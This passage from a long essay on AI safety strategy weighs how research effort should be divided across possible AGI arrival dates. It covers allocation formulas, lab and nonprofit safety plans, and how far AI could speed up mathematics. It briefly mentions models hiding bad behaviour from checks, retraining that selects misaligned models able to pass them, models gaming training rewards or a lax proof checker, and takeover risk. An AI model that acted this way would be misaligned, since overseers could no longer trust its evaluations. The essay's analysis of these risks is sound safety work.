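Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the rows on values and on reflection and bargaining. If the probabilities in those two rows were the same at both dates, the future would be worth only about 4% more in 2035 on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. These are also the hardest rows to estimate. Taylor calls the numbers in both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure about reflection and bargaining.

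Taylor and MacAskill don't rely heavily on the numbers either. They first thought the future would probably be most valuable if AI arrived late, because early arrival looked so chaotic. They changed their minds partly after considering how much more likely China is to dominate at later dates. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put the short scenario first. They mainly want readers to accept that F belongs in the calculation.

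### Direct work, funding and the quality of the future

Forethought's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately can plausibly reduce risk by over 50% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one, so their leverage is probably highest on short timelines. The growth calculation mostly supports this, since advantages of 2.1 to 6 are well above Taylor's threshold of 1.29 and MacAskill's of 1.54. But if the field grows by only 10% a year and the benefit rises with the square root of total work, the advantage is 1.46, which is above Taylor's threshold but below MacAskill's.

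The advice is now partly out of date, because only about thirteen months remain before the end of 2027, down from nearly two years in January 2026. A six-month project to test for deception could still be finished in that time, but a new training method probably couldn't. The scenario has become more likely since January 2026, according to forecasts by Kokotajlo's group, but a new project can now achieve less in it.

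For funders, Forethought favours planning for dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and there won't be time to train enough researchers or start enough good organisations to absorb tens of billions of dollars. With more time, funding can grow gradually, and funders are more likely to get a long period in which they can hire human-level AI workers. They could do this on a huge scale, because every copy has the same skill and nobody has to recruit it. METR estimates that AI has sharply accelerated research at Anthropic, so funders may already be able to use some AI labour this way. If so, money would be more useful on short timelines than Forethought assumed.

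Charitable funding may increase greatly. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, and that the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

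Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a plan to commit 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline, so the fund could become much larger if AI takes longer to arrive. It is unclear how much of the fund would pay for safety research, because it can support many causes. One example Anthropic gives is the effect of AI on workers.

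People who work on the quality of the future should, tentatively, focus on later dates, such as 2045. Their work only matters if people avoid AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if AI arrives late. If the risk of takeover were 40% for AI arriving in 2027 and 15% for AI arriving in 2045, the same improvement to the future would be worth 42% more in the 2045 scenario (0.85 / 0.60). With risks of 10% and 5%, it would be worth less than 6% more, so this reason for favouring late dates is weak for anyone who thinks takeover is unlikely.

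Forethought is unsure whether people could improve the future more at the later date. Researchers have only recently analysed some dangers in depth, including coups carried out with AI, and may find much better ways to prevent them in another decade or two. But by then they will probably have less influence over the projects that matter. Today's companies may take unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems can have experiences, more seriously than a government project in 2045 would.

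### How much extra weight

tlevin turns the case for early dates into a set of weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by March 2031, but expects many of the most important decisions about AI to come later. Greenblatt places 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that.

tlevin multiplies the first share by 3 and the last by 1/3 to allow for leverage, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The weights become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the middle of the distribution moves from about the start of 2035 to about the start of 2030.

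The leverage multipliers can reverse a career decision. Someone could take an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. On Greenblatt's weights, the degree is worth taking because it adds 18 points (40% of the 45 points for 2029 to 2036) and loses the 15 points of work missed before 2029. With the leverage multipliers, it adds 17 points and loses 44.

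The multipliers come from a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. But the degree stops being worthwhile once early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of later work, far below the 3 that tlevin uses. A weaker assumption is that new employees are as effective in their first two years as they are later. If they are half as effective at first, the break-even multiplier doubles to 2.4.

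Research aimed at late dates can be a worse bet than a degree, because a researcher has to guess what AI will be like in 2035, while a policy official with a master's can adapt to whatever exists by then. The mathematician's theory depends less on that guess than most such research does, because a theorem about agents in general may still apply if transformers go out of use.

Delaney would shift the emphasis less, and suggests planning around the date by which a forecast gives a 30% chance of arrival. Ord's forecast gives about a 20% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2038, so that date would be around 2033. Delaney admits that this is very simplistic and that, in principle, people should weigh their impact at every date.

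### Who should concentrate on early dates

In 2022, people debating whether to act as if timelines were short saw that the answer depended partly on how fast the field would grow. The field has since nearly tripled in size, so work done in 2022 did count for more because fewer people were doing it. Researchers today have a smaller version of that advantage, and how long it lasts depends on whether the field keeps growing.

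Serial depth was a reason to start early and not spend too many years on training first. It still is for anything that needs a long sequence of human decisions, such as an international agreement. It also limits another argument for giving early dates extra weight, that people can move to long-term work later if AI progress turns out to be slow. Delaney thinks that switch is generally easier than the reverse, but a community that puts off a ten-year project until 2031 can't finish it by 2035.

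Effort might be worth most in the final period before AI arrives. In 2022, this was a reason to build skills, contacts and organisations for later use. If AI might automate its own research in 2027, the final period may have begun, and people who saved their effort for it should use that effort now. Training still makes sense for people who expect a later date or can learn what they need in a few months.

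The argument from comparative advantage has held up best. Delaney thinks employees of leading AI companies and people in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. A mathematician who already works with a leading company might therefore choose the tests, while one just starting a PhD has more reason to work on the theory.

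## Spreading research across possible dates

The mathematician has to choose between the theory and the tests, but a field of over a thousand people can do both. Its members and funders have to decide how much of the field's effort should go into preparing for each possible date. This division is the community's portfolio.

### From a broad forecast to a mixed portfolio

The first reason to spread effort is that experts disagree. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think that an equally well-informed person who disagrees is very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, but Ord points out that between equals this happens half the time. The experts also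 come from different fields, so nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

Forecasters no longer deserve equal weight once some of their predictions can be checked. Todd found that most groups have underestimated recent progress, which is a reason to give more weight to those that predicted faster progress. This moves the distribution of possible dates earlier but doesn't make it narrow, since even Kokotajlo's group keeps revising its dates.

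Ord warns against responding to a broad forecast by picking whichever credible date is most convenient. If a mayor hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, it would be irresponsible to plan as if it won't, even though the experts find that outcome credible too. Ord also warns against waiting until the date becomes clear, because by then only blunt, hasty responses will be left.

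Planning for the whole distribution means allowing for how different the world may be if AI arrives late. Ord therefore advises people to stay open to approaches that wouldn't work today, to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs companies and governments, and to spend less time following daily AI news.

Late dates also leave time for slow projects to grow. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, and 17 years later over 10,000 people had joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". Hundreds of people now work in that field. Ord picked these examples because they succeeded, so they show how well a slow project can go, but not how often slow projects succeed.

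Ord guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will stay the best about half the time. This guess depends on his own forecast, under which such a project loses about 20% to 40% of its value. To stay ahead, the project must have been 1.25 to 1.7 times as good as the best fast alternative before that loss. On Kokotajlo's March distribution, it would have to be about two to four times as good, so fewer projects would qualify. Ord concludes that the field probably undervalues work that takes five years or more.

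### Hedging and betting

Ord recommends hedging against AI arriving early, which means giving that possibility somewhat more effort than a strict division by probability would, because that is when people will be least prepared. Betting on early arrival would instead mean acting as if AI will arrive early and leaving little effort for other dates.

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more than they do. In his interview with Wiblin, he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He wanted governments to prepare for that while also working on institutions and treaties that may take many years to establish.

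Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and that some may have started betting without meaning to. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know what the whole field is working on, but he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. That is fairly weak evidence, since people may be calling for this work because too few are doing it.

A commenter replying to Ord on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed about broad timelines but denied that the field hedges well. The commenter argued that researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time if AI arrives soon, so more people should be trying to delay it. The commenter also found almost no research reports on how to solve other AI problems on short timelines. Ord and the commenter could both be right, because a field can spend most of its time preparing for early arrival and still neglect the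 work that early arrival makes most urgent.

### How diminishing returns divide the effort

Spreading effort across possible dates can produce the best average result, because effort has diminishing returns. Ord doesn't defend it as a cautious choice that accepts a lower average result to avoid a terrible one. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists, among common mistakes, choosing a plan that minimises regret when another would have more impact.

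Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and the good done in either case equals the square root of the number of researchers who prepared for it. If 100 researchers all prepare for early arrival, they do 10 units of good half the time and none otherwise, for an average of 5. If 50 prepare for each date, they do 7.1 units in either case. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the general rule that when two causes have the same diminishing returns, a funder always does better to split the money evenly.

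Real scenarios differ in probability and leverage, so an even split is rarely the best one. Let x be the share of effort that goes to a scenario, p the scenario's probability and L its leverage. Cotton-Barratt's assumption about problems of unknown difficulty, that each doubling of effort helps about equally, means that returns are logarithmic. The total value is then

V = Σ p × L × ln(x)

A little more effort on one scenario adds value at a rate of p × L / x. In the best division this rate is the same for every scenario, because otherwise the community could do more good by moving people from a scenario with a low rate to one with a high rate. Each scenario's share is therefore proportional to its probability times its leverage:

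x = p × L / Σ(p × L)

For example, give short, medium and long timelines probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, and suppose that work has twice as much leverage on short timelines as on the others. The products are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.25, which add up to 1.30. Dividing each by 1.30 gives shares of about 46%, 35% and 19%. The shares change if returns diminish more slowly:

| How the good done grows with effort | Short | Medium | Long |
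|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 46% | 35% | 19% |
| With the square root | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| In direct proportion | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If returns don't diminish, the whole community should work on short timelines, even though medium ones are more likely. But that answer is very sensitive to the leverage of early work. If the leverage is 1.4 instead of 2, the product for short timelines falls to 0.42 and everyone should move to medium ones. With logarithmic returns, the same change only lowers the share for short timelines from 46% to 38%. This sensitivity matters because the 2 is only an illustration, and Forethought thinks funders probably have more leverage if AI arrives around 2035.

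The example also gives a rough way to tell hedging from betting. Short timelines have a 30% probability, so a community that devotes 46% of its effort to them is hedging. Devoting 90% would be betting, unless the community has good reason to think early work has far more than twice the leverage.

A common shortcut is to divide effort in proportion to each project's chance of proving best, but this can misallocate effort badly. Suppose two projects will both probably fail, and one is ten times as likely to succeed as the other but would be worth a tenth as much if it did. Their expected values are equal, so with the same diminishing returns they deserve equal effort, but the shortcut would give 91% to the likelier one.

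Nobody knows the true probabilities. Anders Sandberg simulated the consequences in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, assuming that value grows with the square root of effort. With two scenarios of known probability, the best rule achieved about 0.8 on average, where 1 is the value of having put all effort into the scenario that happened. An even split achieved 0.71, so ignoring the probabilities lost little more than a tenth of the value. When the probabilities were random guesses, the even split was the best rule. When they were half truth and half noise, it was best to divide effort roughly in proportion to the squares of the probabilities, which is also the best rule for square-root returns when the probabilities are known exactly.

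Sandberg also let the community spend some of its effort on finding out the probabilities. This helped little unless the information took little effort to get, because a better division of research was worth only slightly more than a crude one. Research groups therefore probably shouldn't reorganise each time a forecaster publishes an update.

### What the next researcher should do

The formula describes an ideal community, which differs from the real ones that researchers join. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) used a story to show how individually sensible choices can produce a bad result for the group. A group of chemists wants to discover the structure of an important molecule. X-ray crystallography is more likely to work than guessing with model kits, so every chemist chooses X-rays, nobody tries the models, and they still have not found the structure.

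Kitcher supposed that n chemists using a method have a chance p(1 − e^(−kn)) of success. Here p is the method's chance with unlimited chemists, and k measures how quickly extra chemists help. If there are N chemists in total, the best number to put on the better method is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.02, and the long-run chance of success is 60% for X-rays and 30% for building models. Then 67 chemists should use X-rays and 33 should build models. This gives them a 59% chance of finding the structure, compared with 52% if they all use X-rays. With fewer than about 35 chemists, all of them should use X-rays.

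If AI safety researchers share a forecast and each asks only which scenario matters most, they will all plan for short timelines. Each should instead ask where one more researcher would add the most, which depends on what everyone else is doing.

Suppose a field divides its effort 70/20/10 between short, medium and long timelines. The figures are invented, since nobody has a reliable breakdown of the real field. With the probabilities and leverage used above, extra effort adds value at these rates:

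- short: 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86
- medium: 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25
- long: 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5

The next researcher does the most good by working on long timelines, even though long timelines are the least likely scenario and have half the leverage of short ones. In a field of 1,000 people, about 11 newcomers could join the long-timelines group before work on medium timelines became equally good. After that, newcomers should split between medium and long timelines. The field could grow by about 500 people before short timelines were again the best place for one more researcher.

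The existing division wastes about 12% of the field's effort, because 880 people ideally divided would do as much good as the 1,000 do now. The rates for short and long timelines differ by slightly less than a factor of three, and a researcher's own strengths can easily matter more than that. Someone who is over three times as productive on short-timelines work should therefore do that work.

The result also depends on the leverage figures. If early work has three times normal leverage and late work has a third of normal, as in tlevin's career example, the rates become 1.29 for short timelines, 2.25 for medium and 0.83 for long, so the gap is in medium timelines. A 70% share for short timelines would be right if early work had about 5.4 times the leverage of the rest.

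The economist Robin Hanson used this kind of reasoning to defend his research on whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Critics complained that ordinary AI was more likely. Hanson answered that perhaps 100 times as many people worked on ordinary AI, but it was probably not 100 times as likely.

Which scenario is neglected can change over time. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought it was early arrival, which then meant AI within 20 years. By the median estimates of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as arrival in the following 50 years. But they also judged current work 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival and expected that scenario to receive a tenth as much total effort, so an extra hour of work on it was worth about three times as much (0.22 × 1.5 × 10). In his other model, where work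 attracts more work, an extra hour was worth 1.5 times as much in the late scenario.

Estimates varied so much that using one person's instead of another's could reverse the answer. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither scenario was better by orders of magnitude, so an excellent opportunity in one was often worth more than a typical opportunity in the other. He also suspected that people avoided the early scenario because they feared looking silly when AI failed to arrive. That tendency seems to have reversed since then, if Ord is right about the pleas he sees.

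Other people may respond when someone fills a gap. *Doing good together*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, recommends thinking about the best allocation of the whole community and trying to move the community towards it. It warns against treating everyone else's choices as fixed. If a donor pays for a theory group that another donor would have funded anyway, the group gains little, but the second donor can fund something else, and the first donor deserves some credit for that.

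A gap may also exist for a good reason. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* suggested that donors counterbalance the choices of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. One reply was that such donors might unthinkingly undo a considered decision. Similarly, if 70% of a field does research suited to short timelines because most of its members expect AI by 2028, a newcomer who chooses research suited to long timelines is disagreeing with their forecast and should first find out what they know.

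### Thresholds, shared discoveries and excuses

Small efforts don't always have diminishing returns. Doubling the budget of a global vaccine programme from $1 million to $2 million achieves almost nothing, because neither sum is enough to vaccinate billions of people. Dividing a small budget among several such projects could make them all fail.

Kitcher also considered this case, using a curve that rises slowly until a method has a critical mass of workers, then quickly, then slowly again. If one method could make good use of the entire workforce, everyone should join the better method. If the workforce is more than twice what one method can use, the community can fully staff both.

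So the objection applies mainly to individuals and small teams. A group of 12 that split 46/35/19 across the three scenarios would have about six, four and two people on them, perhaps too few to finish anything. A field of 1,100 people split the same way would have roughly 510, 380 and 210. If 210 people were too few for some project, the field should either assign enough people to it or drop it.

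The formula also mistakenly treats effort on each date as separate, although one discovery may help at several dates. The mathematician's theory would be useful on both medium and long timelines. In the 70/20/10 field, work that counts fully towards both timelines adds value at a rate of 4.75 (2.25 + 2.5), over five times the rate for work that only helps on short timelines.

But another commenter on Ord's essay expected work on short timelines to transfer well to longer ones, and thought transfer in the other direction was usually worse. In the 70/20/10 field, if at least about a fifth of the early work carries over to the two later scenarios and nothing carries over the other way, short timelines are again the best place for the next researcher. The newcomer's work then helps in all three scenarios, and the later ones are less neglected than they looked.

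Much of the disagreement about portfolios therefore depends on how well early work transfers, which nobody has measured. Trained people can move to other problems, but tests for current models may not be useful for later ones. Some early work may do harm if AI arrives late. In the LessWrong discussion of Ord's essay, a reader complained that Anthropic and other companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify building frontier AI, which makes it arrive sooner.

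A portfolio that covers many dates can still lack diversity if its projects rely on the same idea. For example, if every method for short timelines relies on people being able to recognise bad behaviour, all of them may fail when models become good at hiding it.

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) emphasises the assumptions behind research, such as whether future AI will resemble present systems. It treats a line of research as worthwhile if it helps to cover the reasonable assumptions. Its example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for agent foundations, whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

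Almost any unusual project could pass this test, because its supporters will always call its assumptions reasonable. The allocation formula is harder to satisfy. Supporters have to name the scenario in which their project matters, say how likely it is and how much good the work would do there, and count the people already working on it. If probability times leverage is a hundredth of the total, the scenario deserves about 1% of the effort, however neglected it is. The project must also be a good use of that 1%. Supporters can still make up favourable numbers, but others can then dispute them.

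### What four organisations chose

Two AI companies and two nonprofits have answered these questions differently in their plans. The plans are not evidence that any of the answers is right, because no one has yet tried them on superintelligence and each suits the organisation that wrote it. AI companies need methods for models they are about to release, and theorists lead both nonprofits.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). They say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They want an "anytime" approach, one that developers could put in place quickly whenever it became necessary. They therefore concentrate on methods that fit easily into the way companies already train models, such as using AI to help people judge a model's work and monitoring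 models in use. They accept that theory might provide stronger guarantees but doubt that it will be ready in time.

This plan depends more on the kind of AI than on its date, because an anytime method remains useful in 2035 if companies still build AI in roughly the same way. According to Shah and colleagues, if current methods stop improving, much of the research becomes less relevant, but the danger also decreases. If a different kind of AI replaces current methods, many of the plans will no longer be appropriate and the company will have to rethink its approach. Shah and colleagues leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

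Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) presents a plan explicitly for short timelines. The name comes from the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model, then check it for misalignment with many methods at once, including interpretability tools and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause and retrain from an earlier stage. After release, they keep monitoring the model and repeat the process if something looks wrong.

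Anthropic's essay says that "Alignment theory is not tractable in the short term" and that the company will largely have to give up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety. The company hopes that half a dozen largely independent checks will catch any dangerous model of about human-expert ability. One risk is that repeated cycles of checking and retraining will select a misaligned model that passes the checks. With only two or three checks and bad luck, this could happen within a handful of cycles.

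The checks are a portfolio of methods, but all of them are meant for the same period. The essay predicts that they will start to fail once models reason much better than people. The hope is that human-level AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. If Anthropic's models turn out to be poor at that research, the plan has little to offer for the period after the checks start to fail.

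Paul Christiano also expects powerful AI soon but chose to work on theory. In 2026 he returned to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he had founded. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Most of those methods could fail together, for example if very capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the training. Developers might then gain months or years by slowing down, but people busy with immediate threats would struggle to start an ambitious project from scratch, so Christiano wants an alternative to those methods to exist by then.

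ARC wants to explain how a neural network's computations produce its behaviour, well enough to predict how the network will act in new situations. Developers could then train against dangerous behaviour before it appeared. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including some smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years would cut the risk of AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current value, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks this is an exceptional return for one organisation. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

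ARC is a counterexample to the idea that theory belongs only in the part of a portfolio meant for long timelines. A theorist whose project could succeed or fail within a few years can justify it even if timelines are as short as Kokotajlo forecasts. Christiano's numbers are personal guesses, though, and he offered them while recruiting for ARC.

Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, tries to pursue a whole portfolio of alignment research within one organisation. Its founders come from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. They describe their projects as theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail", and hope that any one success would give people better grounds for confidence before anyone trains superintelligence. They think the AI companies' safety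 research has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely experimental.

The benefit of several bets depends on how independent they are. If Resolution made five independent bets, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41%. If all five succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 10%. The areas that interest Resolution rest on fairly different ideas. They include learning theory, game theory, and methods for supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors.

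Resolution also expects partial successes to combine. In one proposed training method, two AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. Game theory might show that the best strategy is safe, but this doesn't help if training never leads the systems to that strategy. Learning theory could show which strategies training can reach. Separate organisations might exchange such ideas only every six months, which would allow about six exchanges if superintelligence is three years away. This is one reason to do the research in one organisation. Another is that AI companies may share their strongest models only with organisations that have good security. Resolution also argues that theory makes automated research safer to rely on.

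Several research directors will choose their own agendas and staff, and report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, equal to about 4–7% of the whole field in 2025. Coefficient Giving has since awarded it $160 million. The basic grant is $108 million, including a small budget for funding other groups. The other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

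Putting so many projects in one place has drawbacks. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, so if it changed its mind, every project would be affected at once. Resolution may also draw experienced researchers away from other groups, and it doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. That makes sense if superintelligence is a few years away, but on long timelines someone needs to train the next generation of researchers.

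In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team's work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying or stopping the race to build it is a higher priority. The team has five members, including Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of the logical induction paper. Its early projects are on what concepts are, when one agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. The team joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up its research. Gillen doesn't know how much this will help, but if it helps enough, the team could finish a theory on medium timelines that would otherwise have been ready only on long ones.

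## What it would mean to do ten years of mathematics in one

If AI sped up theoretical work tenfold, the mathematician's five-year theory would take six months, no longer than the tests. Some forecasts for mathematics put the speedup at about this level, with AI labour fitting ten years of progress into one.

The claim is that mathematicians and their AI systems will get as far in one calendar year as mathematicians would have got in ten at their earlier pace. This is a speed-up factor of 10, where the factor is the number of years of progress, at the earlier human pace, made in one calendar year.

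MacAskill discusses AI causing a "century in a decade" in a podcast episode that Wiblin recommends. That is also a tenfold speed-up, but of progress in general. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and intellectual development into years or months. *Prediction on mathematics and AI* predicts as much progress in mathematics over the next ten years or so as in all of history up to now.

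The last claim may be more modest than a tenfold speed-up, though it sounds far bolder. For most of history very few people did mathematics. If the total amount of mathematics would have doubled in 30 years anyway, doubling it in ten takes only a threefold speed-up.

### Theorems, old problems and new theories

"Progress" could mean proving more theorems each year, solving known problems sooner, or developing a whole new theory sooner. AI could speed these up by very different amounts.

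A tenfold rise in the number of theorems is the easiest to achieve, because AI could prove thousands of minor variations on known results, but it is also worth the least. In a 1994 passage that Collas (2026) quotes, the mathematician William Thurston compared counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. Thurston thought that what mathematicians produce is human understanding, which could shrink while the number of theorems grows. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers worries that fewer people will spend years becoming experts. The literature could then expand enormously within a decade or two with no community left that truly understands it, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

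Solving known problems ten times sooner would mean more, because mathematicians had decided that these problems mattered before AI could solve them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems with no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Such results are hard to turn into a speed-up factor, though, because nobody knows whether people would have solved a given problem the following year or in the next century.

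Reaching a whole theory ten times sooner is harder still, because someone has to find concepts that don't exist yet. Ord gave Wiblin the example of information theory. Before Claude Shannon invented it, people couldn't ask how much information a noisy channel can carry, because they had no formal statement of the vague idea. The question wouldn't have been on any list of open problems.

The mathematician's theory of agents is more like Shannon's theory than a long-standing problem, since much of the work is finding the right definitions. Proving ten times as many theorems in a year might bring it hardly any closer.

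### Why mathematics might speed up first

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical alignment, argued that AI could transform mathematics years before most other work. His main reason was that computers can easily check whether a formal proof is valid, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs without paying a person to judge each one. In other areas where feedback is this easy to get, such as board games and video games, it took fairly little research to make AI superhuman. AI was also improving very fast at mathematics, having gone in four years from struggling with primary-school problems to winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

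To get beyond human ability, a model has to practise on problems that people haven't solved, so a fixed collection of human proofs isn't enough. Hilton thought developers would need to generate varied problems at finely graded levels of difficulty, and to translate ordinary mathematical writing reliably into a formal language such as Lean, because a model may learn to fool a less strict judge. He expected both to be achievable without enormous expense.

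One commenter doubted that translation was necessary and guessed that the Olympiad results came from AI that had become good at checking informal proofs. If so, mathematics may not stay ahead for long, because similar AI judges could soon help train models for software and other work that is fairly easy to check. Hilton agreed that formal proofs hadn't driven the recent results, but he thought training still relied on known answers, which aren't available for problems too hard for people to solve.

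Mathematics has other advantages. A failed proof does no harm, so a model can try again. A company can also run many copies of a model at once, and the work rarely has to wait for a laboratory. Reed (2026), summarising an interview with Resolution's Geoffrey Irving, notes that models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs.

Hilton defined "vastly superhuman" mathematical AI as AI that could, within a couple of hours, return a formal proof or disproof of any statement for which a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. He thought such AI was a serious possibility within four to eight years, between 2029 and 2033, when AI might still do worse than people at most office jobs. His forecast excluded any speed-up from AI doing AI research. A commenter thought this was a large omission, since AI that good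 at checkable tasks would probably accelerate AI research too.

Some mathematicians now expect this sooner. In August 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medallist, was "quite confident" that AI would very soon be robustly superhuman at the work professional mathematicians currently do, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

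*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, which an undergraduate published on the forum LessWrong in December 2024, had already considered what this might mean for alignment research. The author had the impression that people in AI safety thought theory was promising on long timelines and less relevant on short ones, and objected that AI's abilities don't all improve at the same rate. If AI became nearly superhuman at writing Lean proofs while still poor at long-term planning, theorists could have proofs on demand. The bottleneck would then be posing problems, and theory might gain more from AI than any other kind of alignment research.

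The author thought theorists had two or three months to prepare, and advised them to agree on formal definitions of the things they study and to each write a list of 100 to 1,000 questions. The author also advised them to insist on formal proofs, because when models couldn't solve a problem, their answers tended to obscure the gaps. The schedule was too fast, as OpenAI's AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, came 17 months later.

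Preparing was also harder than the author had expected. When a reader asked to see the questions, the author replied that the language for asking them didn't exist yet. Lean users hadn't formalised most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria and much of computational complexity theory. The author started a project to formalise them, but it soon became too big for one student.

### How much of the work AI has to speed up

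Any work that still goes at human speed, as this preparation did, limits the speed-up. Suppose a project takes one unit of time when people do everything. Let a be the automatable share, the fraction of that time spent on work that AI can do faster, and let s be how many times faster AI does it. The rest of the work, 1 − a, takes as long as before, and the automatable part now takes a/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

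speed-up factor = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

The mathematician's theory takes 60 months. If AI can do 54 months of that work 100 times as fast, that work takes about 16 days. The other six months are unchanged, so the theory takes about six and a half months in total, and the speed-up factor is 9.2. The table gives the factor for other values.

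| Automatable share | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Doing ten years of mathematics in one would require AI to do more than 90% of the work. The required share is 91% if AI is 100 times as fast as people, and 95% if it is 20 times as fast. If AI is only ten times as fast, it has to do all of the work.

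AI is already very fast at some tasks. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to get results in a day that might have taken an expert weeks or months. The speedup s for this kind of search is therefore very roughly between 10 and 100.

Penn Engineering's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes a mathematical paper that researchers wrote with AI in three weeks, when it would normally have taken months. The three weeks include the researchers' own work, such as sketching the proofs, so the speed-up is for the whole project. If the usual time is three to six months, the speed-up is a factor of about 4 to 9. But this is only one paper, and people are more likely to write about projects that went well.

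Even much faster AI would add little to these figures. Hilton imagines an AI that does ten years of full-time work, or about 20,000 hours, in about two hours, which makes it 10,000 times as fast as a person. If 90% of the work can be automated, increasing the AI's speed from 100 to 10,000 times a person's raises the overall speed-up factor only from 9.2 to just under 10.

Mathematicians' work has been partly automated before. Ord told Wiblin that until the 20th century they spent about half their time on numerical calculations, all of which calculators then took over. Automating half the work can at most double the pace, even if the calculator is infinitely fast, and nobody at the time thought a singularity was near.

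The formula can also overestimate the speedup, because it leaves out the time people spend reading AI's work. If AI does 95% of the work 100 times as fast, the formula gives a speedup factor of 17. If reading the proofs takes 5% of the project's original duration, the factor falls to 9.

It can also give too low a figure, because mathematicians who could get proofs with almost no effort would work differently. A commenter on Hilton's forecast imagined industries testing dozens of mathematical prototypes a day, when each had once taken six months. Similarly, a theorist who once had time to explore only one definition of "goal" could compare twenty by asking AI what follows from each.

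### More copies or faster thinking

AI companies can speed up research by running more copies of a model or by making each copy think faster. The difference matters most for projects with high serial depth, which involve the long chains of steps that Ord discussed in 2014.

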